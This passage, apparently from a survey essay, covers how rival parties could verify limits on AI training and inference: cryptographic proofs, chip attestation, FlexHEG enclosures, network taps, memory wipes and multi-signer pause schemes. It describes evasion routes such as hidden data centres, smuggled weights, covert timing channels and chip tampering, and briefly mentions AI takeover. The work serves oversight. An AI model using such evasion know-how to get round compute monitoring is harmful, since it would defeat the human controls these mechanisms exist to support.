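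Sable and FlashProve avoid this by replacing the model with a version that uses only whole numbers and behaves a little differently. Solberg's version agrees with the original on the most likely next token at 86.3 per cent of positions in a standard text. For FlashProve, he cites disagreement at 6.8 and 9.4 per cent of positions in two sets of text. Even at the lower rate, a 100-token reply would match throughout less than once in a thousand times, if positions are treated as independent. Consistent with this, Ticong reports that none of 192 ordinary replies matched FlashProve's version at every token. A provider that wants to prove its replies in this strict sense has to serve customers the whole-number version.

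FlashProve also handles no more than 1,024 tokens at once, far fewer than in a long conversation or a day's work by an AI agent. Sable handles 16,384, but its proofs leak information about the model's weights. Solberg estimates that about 19,000 proofs would reveal the weights, so he recommends Sable for models whose weights are already public.

For such models, Merbaum and colleagues have a method that takes much less computation. The server does the matrix multiplications and sends back the results. The customer's computer does the rest of the computation and checks the server's results with a faster form of Freivalds' algorithm. A laptop could use the 400-billion-parameter Llama model this way at 7 to 15 tokens per second, with almost no extra work for the server. The method needs a fast connection, and it cannot keep the model's weights secret.

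These results make one limited use plausible: proving which version of a model is running. *AViD Workshop 2026*, a report from the research organisation FAR.AI, describes this as technically tractable and commercially useful. Outside evaluators could then confirm that the model they tested is the one customers get. The proof would not show whether that model has a hidden disposition to behave badly, because a provider can correctly run a model whose weights produce bad behaviour.

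### Why training is harder

A proof of a reply covers one pass through a model whose weights stay fixed. Training repeats a longer computation up to millions of times. At each step, the model processes a batch of data, the training program works backwards through every layer to find how each weight contributed to the error, and an optimiser adjusts the weights. Each step depends on the one before. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, notes that training often involves random choices, which the proof must also account for.

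The published timings are discouraging. Liang and colleagues cite a system that needs about 15 minutes to prove each step for VGG-11, a small image-recognition network. VeriLoRA, a system for proving fine-tuning (further training that adjusts a finished model), needs about 250 seconds per step for a model with 13 billion parameters. At that rate, proving a million steps would take one GPU about eight years, and a frontier run is far larger. Baker and colleagues estimate that proving a whole training run would cost around 500,000 times as much as the training itself, or about $50 trillion for a $100 million run.

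Another difficulty is that such proofs can hide the data but normally not the training procedure, which is often a trade secret (*A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines*, 2025).

Liang and colleagues avoid the problem by proving the result of training, not the process. The auditor chooses a measure, such as how well the model predicts text. The trainer commits to the finished weights before the auditor chooses the test material, so the trainer cannot tune the model to it. The trainer then proves the model's score. The main operations took 41 to 59 seconds to prove for models of 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and 131 seconds for a model of 13 billion. These timings are for separate operations on 512 tokens, so a complete proof would probably take longer.

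This could support a rule about what a model can do. It would not help A and B, whose agreement limits the computation used to train a model, because A could reach the same score with very different amounts of training.

### A design for verifying frontier training

*Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) gives the most ambitious answer. It proposes proving random samples of a training run rather than all of it. Before training, A would publish a commitment to its procedure, data and starting weights. During training, A's machines would hash six sets of intermediate values in every layer at every step, while the auditor's device hashed the traffic between machines. A would have to fix this record before the auditor chose which steps to test. A would then rerun those steps and prove that a random sample of the values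 was correct, without revealing its data or design.

With 4,605 samples, the auditor would miss an error that affected 1 per cent of the values only once in 10^20 times, but would miss it 63 per cent of the time if it affected only one value in 10,000.

The design fits A and B's agreement well. Each proof would carry a running total of the computation so far and show that the total was still below the agreed limit. If A went over the limit, it could no longer produce a valid proof.

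But much of this exists only on paper:

| Part of the design | Reported from tests | Projected |
|---|---|---|
| Making training exactly repeatable | Slows training by 1.6 to 8.2 per cent for a 7-billion-parameter model on eight GPUs | Similar cost at 405 billion parameters |
| Hashing intermediate values | Slows training by 1.6 to 3.3 per cent | 0.5 to 1.5 per cent with better software |
| Whole system, on the trainer's side | None | 2 to 10 per cent of a $100 million run |
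| Working prototype | None | Within about 36 months |

The projected cost also assumes a fairly convenient way of dividing the work between chips. Making another common way repeatable with current software would reduce the bandwidth between chips by 64 to 89 per cent. The design does not yet cover reinforcement learning, training across several data centres, or mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. These are large gaps, since Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues say that reinforcement learning and mixture-of-experts models are increasingly important at the frontier.

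The most serious risk, which they acknowledge, is that nobody has produced a zero-knowledge proof of the backward part of training for a model with even a million parameters. They say a fundamental obstacle there would force them to rethink the protocol. They presumably mean a proof in floating-point arithmetic, since they credit VeriLoRA with proving backward steps in whole numbers. They have a detailed design with a few tested parts and 13 open problems, so the title's "is possible" is stronger than the evidence.

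### Recomputing, refereeing and fingerprinting

If someone the parties trust can see the weights and data, simpler methods are enough. An inspector can rerun a random sample of the work and compare the results, and the computation this takes grows only with the size of the sample. But because of the rounding described above, honest results can differ slightly. The inspector then has to accept small differences, and a cheat can keep its changes small enough to pass.

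One remedy is to make every run identical. The 2024 paper *Optimistic verifiable training by controlling hardware nondeterminism* does this by training at higher precision than necessary, rounding the intermediate results and sharing the rounding decisions in borderline cases. With this method, training two small models gave exactly the same results on three types of Nvidia GPU. The larger model had 117 million parameters.

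Exact repetition also lets a referee settle disputes with little computation. Suppose two parties run the same 1,024 training steps and end with different weights. They compare commitments to their weights at step 512. If these match, the runs diverged later, so they compare step 768 next; if not, they compare step 256. After ten comparisons they have found the first step where they differ, and the referee needs to rerun only that step. Gensyn's Verde system uses this approach. BlockEden.xyz's *Gensyn's Judge* (2026), a blog post, describes it as producing identical results on Nvidia and AMD chips. Without that property, two honest parties could differ at the first step, so a mismatch would not show that either had cheated.

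A dispute starts only if somebody reruns the work and objects. Buterin calls this a "1 of N" system, because it needs one honest checker. But that checker must have the weights and the data, and A will not give either to B. The method therefore suits open projects, or companies with a common inspector, much better than it suits rivals.

TOPLOC, from the company Prime Intellect, allows for differences between honest runs. The provider stores a compact fingerprint of the largest intermediate values behind a reply, and a verifier with the same model recomputes those values and checks that they are close enough. Checking a reply is much faster than generating it because the verifier has the whole reply and can process its tokens together. The fingerprint takes 258 bytes for every 32 tokens.

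*TOPLOC* reports that its method caught every change to the model, prompt and numerical precision in tests on several types of GPU, and raised no false alarms. This is a strong result, but n tests without an error are still compatible with a true error rate of up to about 3/n, so a thousand clean runs would not rule out three false alarms per thousand. That rate would be noticeable in a service with millions of users. A provider that designs its cheating around the fingerprint may also be harder to catch than one that simply swaps the model.

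*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method in which the prover commits to all the intermediate values of a run, then opens only a few random paths from the output back to the input. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the commitment took 5.8 milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for a full zkLLM proof. However, a single check gives a weaker guarantee than a full proof. The method works best when there are many queries and the provider has something to lose if caught cheating. Each check also reveals some of the weights, which matters if they are secret.

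### Machines that nobody declared

All these methods start from a computation the prover has declared, so they would not reveal a hidden data centre, just as the exchange's tree did not reveal the bank loan.

To narrow the gap at a declared site, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes putting taps on every wire between a data centre and the outside world. The taps would hash everything that enters or leaves, and an auditor could later demand the data behind any hash. This would make it harder for A to pass work to other machines unnoticed. For a run spread over several sites, a reader of Naci's *A system overview for near-term low-trust AI compute* suggests monitoring all of them and requiring that whatever leaves one site match what enters another.

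A hidden site can also affect an honest-looking run at a declared site. A could train a model in secret for months, bring the weights to its declared data centre, commit to them as "starting weights" and truthfully prove that it trained them for one more day. Requiring both companies to generate their starting weights from a public random number would prevent this. But A could still bring in training text written by a larger hidden model, or use the hidden model at the hidden site.

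## Chips and devices that report what they have run

A cryptographic proof of a large computation takes a great deal of computing because the verifier assumes nothing about the machine that did the work. If the verifier trusts one component of the machine, that component can report what ran with much less computing, but the report is reliable only if the component deserves that trust. In *Verifiable Compute & Building Trust in Agentic Supply Chains*, a talk published by FAR.AI, the developer of one such system puts its overhead at 10 per cent of the computing, a tiny fraction of what FlashProve's proofs need.

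### How a chip attests to its software

Suppose Company A says that its chips run only an approved training program, which stops at the agreed limit. Attestation lets B check this in four steps, each of which requires an assumption.

The chip maker first puts a secret signing key into each chip at the factory and publishes a matching public key. Anyone can then use the public key to check whether a signature was made with the secret key. B must assume that the maker kept no copy of the secret key and that A cannot get it out of the chip, because anyone who had it could sign false reports on an ordinary computer.

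When the chip starts, it measures each layer of software by hashing it before running it, and stores the hashes where later software cannot change them. Nothing can measure the first piece of code, so B has to take that code on trust, along with the circuits that run it. The code, the circuits and the key form the root of trust. If any of them is compromised, B cannot rely on any report the chip makes.

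B then sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs a report that contains this number and the stored hashes. Without the number, A could change the software and resend a report from before the change. B must also assume that nobody altered the program after the chip measured it. A trusted execution environment is designed to prevent such alterations. It is a part of the processor that isolates a program from everything else on the machine, including software that the machine's owner controls.

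Finally, B checks the signature against the maker's public keys and compares the hashes with a list of approved programs. A match shows that A loaded exactly the approved program, but B still has to trust that the reviewers read it properly and were right about what it does.

Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, already has most of this. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes keys fused into the chip at manufacture, a start-up process that accepts only signed firmware (the low-level software built into a device), and reports from the chip, which a trusted execution environment on the server's main processor checks. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) explains how companies are extending the method to training. The hardware keys sign a record of the starting software and a temporary key, which then signs any code and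 data the machine loads later. An auditor who receives the full logs can confirm that they match the signatures. The developer in the FAR.AI talk says it recorded the production of the model MindEye 2 in roughly this way and verified the model's test results without repeating the work.

Even without tampering, a report covers only the chip that makes it. A could run the approved program on 9,000 chips and something else on another 1,000, so B needs a count of A's chips from some other source. According to Petrie and Aarne, Nvidia's system also worked only within a single server in April 2025, while frontier training uses thousands of servers. Ansari describes a similar limit as current a year later but relies on work from 2025, so Nvidia may since have removed it.

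### The FlexHEG design

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system, FlexHEG, for states that cannot agree on any human inspector. A sealed enclosure would hold each AI chip, its memory and a second, much simpler chip called the guarantee processor. All data entering or leaving the AI chip would pass through the guarantee processor, which could inspect, encrypt and sign it.

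The guarantee processor would be small and its design public, so both sides could study the design and compare it with scans of finished chips picked at random. B would no longer have to trust an H100, which has 80 billion transistors and a secret design. Petrie and Aarne also suggest using three guarantee processors from different manufacturers and accepting an answer when two of them agree.

The enclosure protects all this from the owner. If its sensors detect a break-in, it wipes the secret keys, and the chip can never sign a believable report again. It could also blow tiny fuses that disable the AI chip for good. IBM and Private Machines already sell four small security devices with the top US rating for this kind of protection. Nobody has publicly broken them, but Petrie and Aarne think a state could probably defeat today's best enclosures. An AI chip is also harder to enclose, because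 it can give off 1,200 watts of heat that the enclosure has to let out.

To apply A and B's training limit, the guarantee processors would have to count operations across many chips, and a simple running total would count some operations twice. Suppose chip 1 does 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip 2, which does 1,000 more and sends its result back. If each chip adds the incoming total to its own, chip 1 now records 5,000 operations, although only 3,000 took place. Petrie and Aarne therefore have each guarantee processor keep a separate count for every chip that contributed. When new data arrive, the processor replaces a chip's old count with the higher one instead of adding the two. The list for a million chips would take up only about 30 megabytes.

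A could still bring in weights from an earlier run and pass them off as ordinary data, as it could at a data centre that proves its work cryptographically. Petrie and Aarne propose that the system hash incoming data and require either that an auditor confirm where the data came from or that A show that the same hash already existed some months earlier. Suppose the limit is 10^26 operations per run and the wait is three months. They estimate that A would then need at least 30 months to reach 10^27 operations by restarting from its own results. A could still get around the limit this way, but too slowly for it to be much use in a race.

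The rules are software, so they can change after the chips are installed if enough of the agreed key holders sign the new version. Petrie and colleagues suggest that the guarantee processor could require regular updates, for example every three months, and block the chip if none arrived. This would get security fixes onto every device, including those whose owners didn't want to install them.

### Auditing or blocking

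The same hardware can record what a chip does for someone to check later, or stop the chip from breaking the rules.

For auditing, the guarantee processor might store hashes of the chip's memory at random moments. A would later produce the matching memory contents, along with the code and data that show how each snapshot led to the next. This exposes A's methods to the auditor, so Petrie and Aarne also consider checks that run inside the enclosure and release only a verdict. In both cases the enclosure only has to show whether someone has opened it, because a party that wants to cheat in secret will not risk leaving evidence of tampering.

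Blocking requires more of the enclosure. A party that has decided to abandon the agreement openly does not mind leaving signs of tampering, so the enclosure has to disable the chip before anyone can get past the rules. But blocking solves the problem of reports that arrive after the cheater has secured its gain, because A gains nothing from a chip that will not run.

Mistakes also do more harm under blocking. If a check wrongly flags an honest training run, auditing leads to an awkward conversation for A, while blocking could halt thousands of chips. Petrie and Aarne expect such errors where the check infers what a program is doing from general patterns like memory use and traffic between chips. According to Ansari, the FlexHEG team itself thinks fully automatic checking on the device is unlikely to be feasible, partly because states would see it as a violation of their sovereignty. Auditing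 looks like the more realistic use for some time.

Neither use is close to ready. Petrie and Aarne estimate that if a chip maker built the hardware into its products, those chips would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older ones at the frontier. Adding it to existing machines would be quicker, for example by replacing the card that connects a server to the network. They wanted FlexHEG ready for large-scale use by 2027, but the prototype they mention only measures power use. Ansari reported in April 2026 that nobody had manufactured the full design or tested it against physical attack, so 2027 now seems very unlikely.

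### Devices outside the chip

A meter or a tap on a cable works without any help from the chip, so B can use one even if it suspects the chip's maker of helping A. But someone has to supply the device. B would not believe the hashes from the network taps that Cankaya and colleagues propose if A supplied the taps, and A would fear that taps supplied by B were sending A's secrets to B.

Their solution is to let A monitor what the hashing device sends to B. The device sends its results along an optical fibre, and a passive splitter, which contains no processor, diverts a copy of the light to A. A computes the hashes itself and confirms that B is receiving those and nothing else, while another optical part stops A from interfering with B's copy. Each side relies on its own electronics and on components simple enough for both to inspect, so the design doesn't need a chip that both sides trust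 to be free of sabotage. Cankaya and colleagues cite a survey which found that no single technique can give two rivals that assurance against a highly capable adversary.

A could also hide messages in innocent-looking traffic, for instance in the exact timing of packets or in fields that normally hold arbitrary numbers. The device therefore changes the timing and overwrites those fields with random numbers that neither party can choose. The parties generate these numbers with a remote coin-flipping protocol. Usually, each party commits to a secret number, then both reveal their numbers and combine them.

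B can later pick some of the hashes and have A replay the computations behind them in a separate secure facility. If A had misreported one record in a thousand, 3,200 challenges would have a 96 per cent chance of catching it. Cankaya and colleagues expect a small team of engineers to need a few months to build a demonstration device. A would have to store all the traffic for as long as B might ask about it, and somebody would have to watch the building for extra cables and hidden transmitters.

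Taps between the servers would reveal more about the computation. Baker and colleagues consider these more practical than taps on individual chips, because servers exchange data at around 100 gigabytes per second, while a chip and its memory exchange terabytes per second. But Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, points out that a tap at one level of the network can miss traffic that stays at a lower level. A and B would also have to agree on exactly what to hash, because otherwise their hashes would never match. *Network Traffic Hashing*, by Amodo Design, an engineering firm that builds and tests such devices, lists several things that "hashing all network traffic" could mean, from hashing whole packets to hashing only their contents.

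Power meters are simpler and most data centres already have them, but they provide only coarse information. Ansari notes that a language model called BLOOM used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day during training, an average of 150 kilowatts. A site with 100,000 chips drawing 1,200 watts each would use 120 megawatts, so a run of BLOOM's size would be too small to notice in the total. A much larger run would be noticeable, but a climate simulation may draw the same power as a training run. Ansari found no study of how often power readings alone lead to the wrong conclusion. Programs that combine power with other signals, such as network traffic and memory use, have recognised AI training with 95 per cent accuracy. Nobody has systematically tested them on operators who were trying to evade detection, which is the case that matters to B.

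Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* proposes limiting traffic instead of interpreting it. The operator would divide its chips into small groups and restrict each group's outside connection so that it is fast enough to answer users' requests but too slow to train a new frontier model at a tolerable cost. A router would also assign requests to groups at random, making it harder for the groups to cooperate on a hidden training run. The weakness is that developers are learning to train with less communication. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters over ordinary internet connections, although it is unclear whether this approach can produce models that match the frontier.

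### Wiping the memory

A tap at the edge of a data centre does not stop A from running a secret computation inside and leaving the result there. A could train a model in spare hours, keep the unfinished weights on its drives and resume the next night. B could prevent this by requiring A to erase its machines regularly and prove that it had done so.

Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes* describes a way to do this without trusting A's hardware. The verifier sends a short random seed, which the machine uses to compute enough values to fill its memory, each depending on earlier ones. The verifier then asks for the values at random locations and allows about a millisecond for each answer. In that time, the processor Amodo tested could compute about 40,900 hashes, but recreating a missing value would take at least 65,536. A machine that keeps answering correctly must have stored the values, which leaves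 almost no room for anything else.

On a Raspberry Pi, a small hobby computer, the method erased more than 1,900 of 2,000 megabytes of working memory, as well as an attached drive. For a server with Nvidia's much larger GB200 chips, Amodo estimates that erasure would take 43 minutes without the drives and over 24 hours with them. It based the second figure on filling a single one-terabyte drive and scaling the time up to 15 terabytes, not on wiping a whole rack, as some accounts say. Filling the drive took about 95 minutes because it slowed to a small fraction of its advertised speed. Writing to several drives at once might shorten the total time considerably.

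According to the same accounts, more than 100 terabytes per rack would remain unwiped. This figure is an inference about spare capacity inside the drives, which the computer normally can't reach but a determined owner might. Amodo expects to get the unwiped memory below about one gigabyte, apparently without counting this spare capacity. Network switches also have memory, and Amodo hasn't yet worked out how to erase it.

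The drives are the main obstacle, and Amodo plans to look at data centres that keep them separate from the computing servers. If every server could then wipe itself at the same time in 43 minutes, a daily wipe would take up about 3 per cent of the machines' working day. The wipes must be simultaneous because otherwise A could move its secret weights to a machine that had already been wiped.

### Twenty mechanisms on one scale

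Ansari's taxonomy, published in April 2026, is the broadest attempt to grade such proposals. It rates 20 mechanisms for monitoring, verification and enforcement on a four-point scale. Some mechanisms appear at more than one level because they have both easy and hard versions.

| Rating | What it means | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | Products or working prototypes exist | Physical inspection, power metering, cloud billing records, export controls |
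| Near-term | Needs engineering but no basic research | Registers of chips, software that checks a chip's location, attestation built on commercial hardware |
| Requires R&D | Plausible, but without working prototypes | Operation counters on chips, proof of training, FlexHEG, off-switches, attestation that could withstand a state |
| Speculative | A concept with no clear route to a product | Training runs that need several parties' cryptographic approval |

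Ansari considers which mechanisms suit domestic regulation, agreements between two states, treaties among many, and self-regulation by companies. A government regulating its own companies can rely largely on existing mechanisms. A treaty among many states most needs operation counters, proof of training and hardware enforcement, all of which still require research.

There may also be limited time to introduce these features. A few companies now make nearly all advanced chips, so a few governments could require them to add such features. Ansari expects that leverage to fade between roughly 2032 and 2036. Ansari uses an earlier estimate of 18 months to four years for development, followed by another four years for the new chips to spread, so work that began in April 2026 would lead to widespread use between late 2031 and 2034.

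Ansari acknowledges that the ratings are one person's reading of the literature. The list oddly omits network taps and memory wipes, which might arrive sooner because they do not depend on redesigned chips. Physical inspection, which is part of Ansari's core set for a treaty, is deployable now. The finding therefore applies much more to technical verification than to verification in general, and two states that signed a treaty this year would have to rely mostly on inspectors.

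### When the owner is the suspect

Trusted execution environments were developed for cloud computing, where customers rent machines and want to keep their data from other customers and from the provider's software. Physical attack was a minor concern, because a cloud provider caught opening its own machines to steal customers' data would lose its business. Nvidia does not claim that its system withstands sophisticated physical tampering. Researchers with physical access to the machines have broken the protections of trusted execution environments already in commercial use.

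In the agreement between A and B, A normally has physical access to the chips, because it owns them and keeps them in its own building for years. It can also practise tampering with spare ones. Petrie and Aarne think attestation from existing chips may still be good enough within one country, where a company would struggle to hide a major effort to defeat it. They are much less confident when a state owns the chips.

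Ansari argues that even then the protection does not have to be perfect. Opening chips one at a time is slow, and a state that wanted a secret frontier run would have to do it thousands of times. Suppose A tampered with 1,000 of its 100,000 chips and left a visible trace on each. If B's inspectors examined 300 chips at random, they would have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of the altered chips. Ansari therefore recommends the standard that nuclear inspectors use, under which tampering need not be impossible as long as it leaves evidence.

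The calculation fails for an attack that works on every chip at once. A flaw in shared firmware might let A falsify every report without opening a single enclosure, and sabotage during design or manufacturing would affect a whole production run. In either case, inspectors would find no broken seals. Independent attackers have to search for these failures before anyone relies on a device, but little such work has been done. Lucid Computing cites a review by Amodo that ranks adversarial testing among the least developed parts of the field.

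Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes an 18-month project to help close this gap. One side builds a device and the other tries to break it. The device is a module that starts before the rest of the server, checks the firmware and signs readings of power use. One target is to match the H100's known relation between power and computation to within 10 per cent. That error would be acceptable for many purposes, but at a site with 100,000 chips it could hide the work of 10,000. Petrie and Aarne, who considered similar modules for FlexHEG, add that such modules are easy to install but sit away from the main flow of data, so an attacker may find their readings easier to fake.

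Random checks for tampering also require B's inspectors to enter A's data centre and handle its chips, and taps require someone to watch the building. With these devices, however, the people on site can check seals, cables and serial numbers instead of reading A's code. They learn far less about A's methods this way, so A is more likely to let them in.

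## Control split between several key holders

A FlexHEG device installs any update that carries the right signatures, so whoever holds the signing keys controls the chips. If one government held all the keys, it could control everyone else's machines remotely. Cryptographers have known since the 1970s how to divide a key so that no single holder can use it.

### Dividing a key

Shamir (1979), in *How to Share a Secret*, describes eleven scientists who want to lock their documents in a cabinet that any six or more of them, but no fewer, can open. With ordinary padlocks, they would need 462 locks, and each scientist would have to carry 252 keys. Shamir's method, called secret sharing, needs only one number per person.

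Suppose the secret is 5, and any two of three people should be able to recover it. The person dividing the secret picks a random slope, say 3, and draws the line y = 5 + 3x. The three people receive the line's heights at x = 1, 2 and 3, which are 8, 11 and 14. Two points determine a line, so any two people can work out its height at x = 0, which is the secret. One person alone has only one point, and a line through that point could lead to any secret. If three people are required instead of two, the line is replaced by a curve that three points determine. The real scheme uses arithmetic that wraps around at a prime number, so that anyone with too few pieces learns nothing about the secret.

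Shamir's example is a company that wants three executives to sign every cheque. A machine combines their pieces of the company's signing key, signs the cheque and destroys the assembled key. But someone who had tampered with the machine could copy the whole key before it was destroyed. Threshold signatures, invented later, avoid this because nobody assembles the key. Each holder computes part of a signature from their own piece, and the parts combine into one valid signature.

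With k-of-n approval, each of n holders has their own complete key, and the device requires signatures from any k of them. In the code Petrie and Aarne give for FlexHEG, the device hashes the proposed update, checks each signature against a list of authorised signers, ignores duplicates and signatures from anyone not on the list, and accepts the update at the kth valid signature. The device could require more signatures to replace the whole system than to adjust one setting within an agreed range. An update can also change the list of signers or the value of k, so any k holders could permanently remove the others.

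### Machines outside the rule

This enforcement works only on chips that contain the mechanism, and only if nobody has broken it. Suppose A and B agree that any training run above their limit needs both signatures. B's refusal to sign would stop A's chips that have the mechanism, but not 10,000 older ones that A had kept in a warehouse. B would still need a count of A's chips and inspections for tampering. Petrie and colleagues expect that an international system would have to monitor the factories and register all powerful AI chips. They concede that even then, a state that makes its own chips could gradually leave the system by producing ones without the mechanism.

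The key holders need checking too. A signature proves that its holder signed, but proving that a holder did not sign is much harder. Petrie and Aarne think this would probably take evidence from every device that contains the holder's private key. Without that evidence, an international body could publicly refuse permission while secretly signing for an ally.

### Buterin's weekly signatures

Buterin proposed the weekly signatures in January 2025 as a way to cut the world's computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for one to two years if legal liability proved too weak. He argued that a year of emergency effort can easily be worth a hundred years of complacent work.

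A trusted chip in industrial AI hardware would check each week for signatures from all three international bodies. The same signatures would authorise either every machine or none. The chip could also require a zero-knowledge proof that the signatures had appeared on a blockchain, which would prevent the bodies from secretly signing for an ally. Cryptography cannot settle who would choose the bodies, which is a question of legitimacy.

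Requiring a chip to get regular permission to keep running is more reliable than sending it a stop command, because the chip's owner controls what reaches it and could block the command. Petrie and colleagues point out that letting a permission expire is the only dependable way to switch the chip off remotely. This requires a clock inside the chip that the owner cannot turn back.

Buterin gives several reasons for this design. If AI systems close to superintelligence began to do things that risked catastrophe, people would want to slow down, and until then the ability to pause would do developers little harm. Computing power has mattered in every generation of AI, so he expects a limit on hardware to survive changes in technique better than most rules. Cutting the available computing power by a factor of 10 to 100 could also decide whether a runaway AI won a fast-moving fight against people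 trying to stop it.

Buterin also wants to limit the scheme's reach. A cut of 90 to 99 per cent could be made without covering laptops or forcing harsh measures on small countries. He thinks the nuisance of getting a signature every week would discourage governments from extending the scheme to consumer devices. This reason is fairly weak, because Petrie and Aarne note that permissions can arrive by any channel, even on machines with no internet connection. His case against exemptions is stronger. A law that ordered data centres to shut down would probably spare the armed forces, whereas a chip that accepts only universal signatures cannot make exceptions. Random inspections could check that the hardware contained the chip.

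A cut of 90 per cent is possible only if at least 90 per cent of the world's computing power has the chip. Replacing older hardware would take years, and until then a pause would most affect those who had bought the new machines. The signers could also be reluctant to act because a pause allows no exceptions. If hospitals and power grids came to rely on AI, a pause would shut down their systems along with the dangerous ones.

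FlexHEG's designers have considered a partial remedy in which, when permission expired, chips that serve users would fall back on a restricted set of permanently allowed uses, while research chips would stop. But nobody could reliably fix a flaw in the permanent rules, because owners could refuse the correction.

Buterin calls liability and the pause "temporary stopgaps" because he expects laptops to catch up soon. He would use the time to build defences against the ways an AI might take over, such as hacking, engineered disease and manipulation.

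### What three signers can prevent

Suppose that each of the three bodies wrongly withholds its signature in one week out of a hundred, perhaps because of a lost key or a political quarrel, and that their mistakes are independent. Under Buterin's rule, the chips run without interruption for a year only if all 156 weekly signatures arrive. The chance of this is 0.99 to the power 156, or 21 per cent, so the chance of at least one mistaken stop is 79 per cent. If any two signatures were enough, a mistaken stop would require two failures in the same week. The chance of that is about 0.03 per cent in any week and 1.5 per cent over a year.

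Suppose each body has a 10 per cent chance of capture, meaning that someone else can dictate whether it signs. To prevent a pause that the honest bodies want, an attacker must control enough bodies to supply the required signatures. If all three bodies must sign, the chance of this is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1 per cent. If only two must sign, it is 2.8 per cent. When all three must sign, an attacker can force a stop by controlling just one body, and the chance that at least one is captured is 27 per cent.

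| Rule | A mistaken stop within a year | An attacker can prevent a pause | An attacker can force a stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 79% | 0.1% | 27% |
| 2 of 3 | 1.5% | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| 4 of 5 | 5% | 0.05% | 8% |

The inputs are invented, but they illustrate how Buterin's rule very reliably allows a pause while doing little to prevent an unwarranted one. With these inputs, a four-of-five rule does better than Buterin's in every column, although five suitable bodies may be hard to find.

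Schneier on Security's *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* (2025) reports that the International Association for Cryptologic Research needed keys from all three trustees to count the votes in its 2025 election. One trustee lost his key, and nobody could recover the result. According to heise online's *WTF*, the association had thought collusion between trustees was a much greater danger than locking itself out.

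The International Association for Cryptologic Research decided to repeat its election with a two-of-three rule, under which any two of the three trustees can decrypt the result, so two could collude. A reader of Bruce Schneier's post about the election suggested three of five instead, since this would tolerate two lost keys and still stop two dishonest trustees from colluding. Shamir had recommended the same pattern in 1979: if k keys are needed, the total number should be 2k − 1.

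### When signers fail together

These calculations multiply the signers' separate chances of failure, which is valid only if the failures are independent. Suppose there is also a 2 per cent chance that a single attack captures every signer. The chance that an attacker can prevent a pause under three of three then rises from 0.1 to 2.1 per cent. Under four of five it is still about 2 per cent, so adding signers does little against a shared weakness. Shared mistakes would also remove the advantage of two of three. If all three bodies always failed in the same weeks, two of three and three of three would both give a 41 per cent chance of a mistaken stop in a year.

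Schneier on Security's *North Korean Hackers Steal $1.5B in Cryptocurrency* (2025) reports the theft of $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit. Bybit's wallet needed at least three signers, according to NCC Group's *In Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack*. Trail of Bits' *How Threat Modeling Could Have Prevented the $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025) explains that the thieves altered the web interface that all the signers used, so they did not have to steal three keys. Each signer saw what looked like a routine transfer but approved a change that gave the thieves control of the wallet. Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft* adds that the signers did not check the full details on the separate devices that held their keys.

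Buterin's signers would be harder to fool in this way because they would approve the same simple message every week. The Bybit attack is a more relevant warning for FlexHEG, whose updates are long programs that no official can read at a glance.

Attackers can also target the signers. In April 2026, someone took over the administrative powers of the Security Council of Drift, a cryptocurrency project, and stole about $280 million. Bloomberg's *A $280 Million Crypto Hack Exposes a Human Weak Link in DeFi* (2026) reports that observers suspected the attacker of manipulating people.

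International bodies could share weaknesses unrelated to their keys. Three nominally separate organisations might depend on the same government for most of their money, or ask the same AI model whether a pause was justified. Anyone assessing Buterin's scheme would therefore have to examine the bodies' budgets, suppliers and advisers as closely as the cryptography.

### Rules set by a quorum of states

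The signers of a FlexHEG update can write the rules, rather than only say yes or no like Buterin's signers. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) recommends a small group of approvers, mainly major states or blocs, all of whom must sign any change. Smaller states could form a bloc and act as one approver. This gives each approver a veto, so none can rewrite the rules for its own benefit without the others' consent. But the veto also makes the system slow and lenient, because a new restriction passes only when the approver least worried about AI accepts it.

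Because the rules expire every few months, every chip would lock if the approvers could not agree on a new version. One approver could exploit this by refusing to sign until the others made concessions. An approver that had secretly bypassed the device on its own chips would be more dangerous, because it could disable everyone else's chips by refusing to sign. Buterin's scheme has the same weakness, since a state with a hidden stock of unrestricted chips would need to capture only one of the three bodies to disable everyone else's.

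The paper's remedy is to make it easier to extend the current rules than to change them, for example by requiring only a majority for an extension. But with three approvers, two could still refuse together and make demands of the third. If one signature were enough, no approver could make demands by refusing, but a state could publicly agree to stricter rules while secretly extending the old ones for some of its data centres.

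Chips could reveal such cheating by reporting which version they run, but a state might claim to have lost those chips. Another option is to keep each approver's key in a device that will not sign two conflicting versions. The details of this design still need research.

If states voted by supermajority instead, no single state could cause a deadlock, but a group of them could act together against one. Suppose a change needs seven of ten votes. A state with three votes could not stop the others from slowing down a type of chip that it uses more than any other state does, or from pressing it to share its technology. Major states would therefore probably insist on a veto, though they might give it up if they feared that one of them would become too powerful and did not know which.

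*International Security Applications* considers accepting the veto, so that AI development continues only while every major party consents. This is more reasonable if the chips that serve users can keep working during a deadlock.

The threshold should be different when governments license individual users. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests that a signature from any one of several major states could be enough. A user would lose the use of a chip only if all of those states refused to sign, so one hostile government could not shut down a company it disliked. This rule would be useless for a pause, because any one state could keep the chips running.

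### Several approvals inside one laboratory

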